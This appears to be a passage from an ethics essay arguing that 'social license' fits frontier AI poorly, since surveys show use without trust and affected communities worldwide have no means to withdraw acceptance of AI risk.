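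The surveys fit this explanation. Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more even as more of them expected it to do harm. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Some regular users do so because their employer requires it.

Even if using ChatGPT counted as accepting the risk, its 800 million users are only a tenth of humanity, and they can't accept a risk for the rest. Their use matters more under Hansson's theory of fair exchange, since they at least get something in return for the risk. Paying customers also help fund the next model, which gives them some responsibility for it and some power if they leave together.

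### When no community can withdraw

A mine needs one particular piece of land, so the people who live there can make the mining company listen. Towns can also refuse a data centre, and some have done so over electricity prices and noise, but the developer can usually build it elsewhere. If it does, the town avoids the noise but remains just as exposed to any extinction risk from AI.

Most of the groups that can put pressure on a developer do not have the strongest complaint against it. OpenAI's staff forced the return of their chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and in 2018 Google let a military AI contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. Large customers and investors have similar power. A farmer in Peru has no job at the company to quit, no contract to cancel and no shares to sell, and her government may have no influence over a company in San Francisco.

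Even broad public acceptance can collapse, and governments may then act, as they eventually did over atmospheric nuclear testing. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany could decide to close its nuclear power stations because it had seen a disaster, still had a functioning government and had legal power over the plants. To prevent an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, people would have to withdraw their acceptance beforehand, based on smaller accidents that companies may not disclose.

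Social license is a poor metaphor for frontier AI, because withdrawing a license normally stops something. Developers arguably lack a social license, since nobody has given them one, yet they can carry on without it. For the people most exposed and least connected, social license will remain a metaphor unless some institution turns their refusal into an order that a developer must obey. Until then, they can still use the idea in Breakey's more modest way, by telling a government, their own or another, that a company has lost the public's acceptance and asking it to step in.
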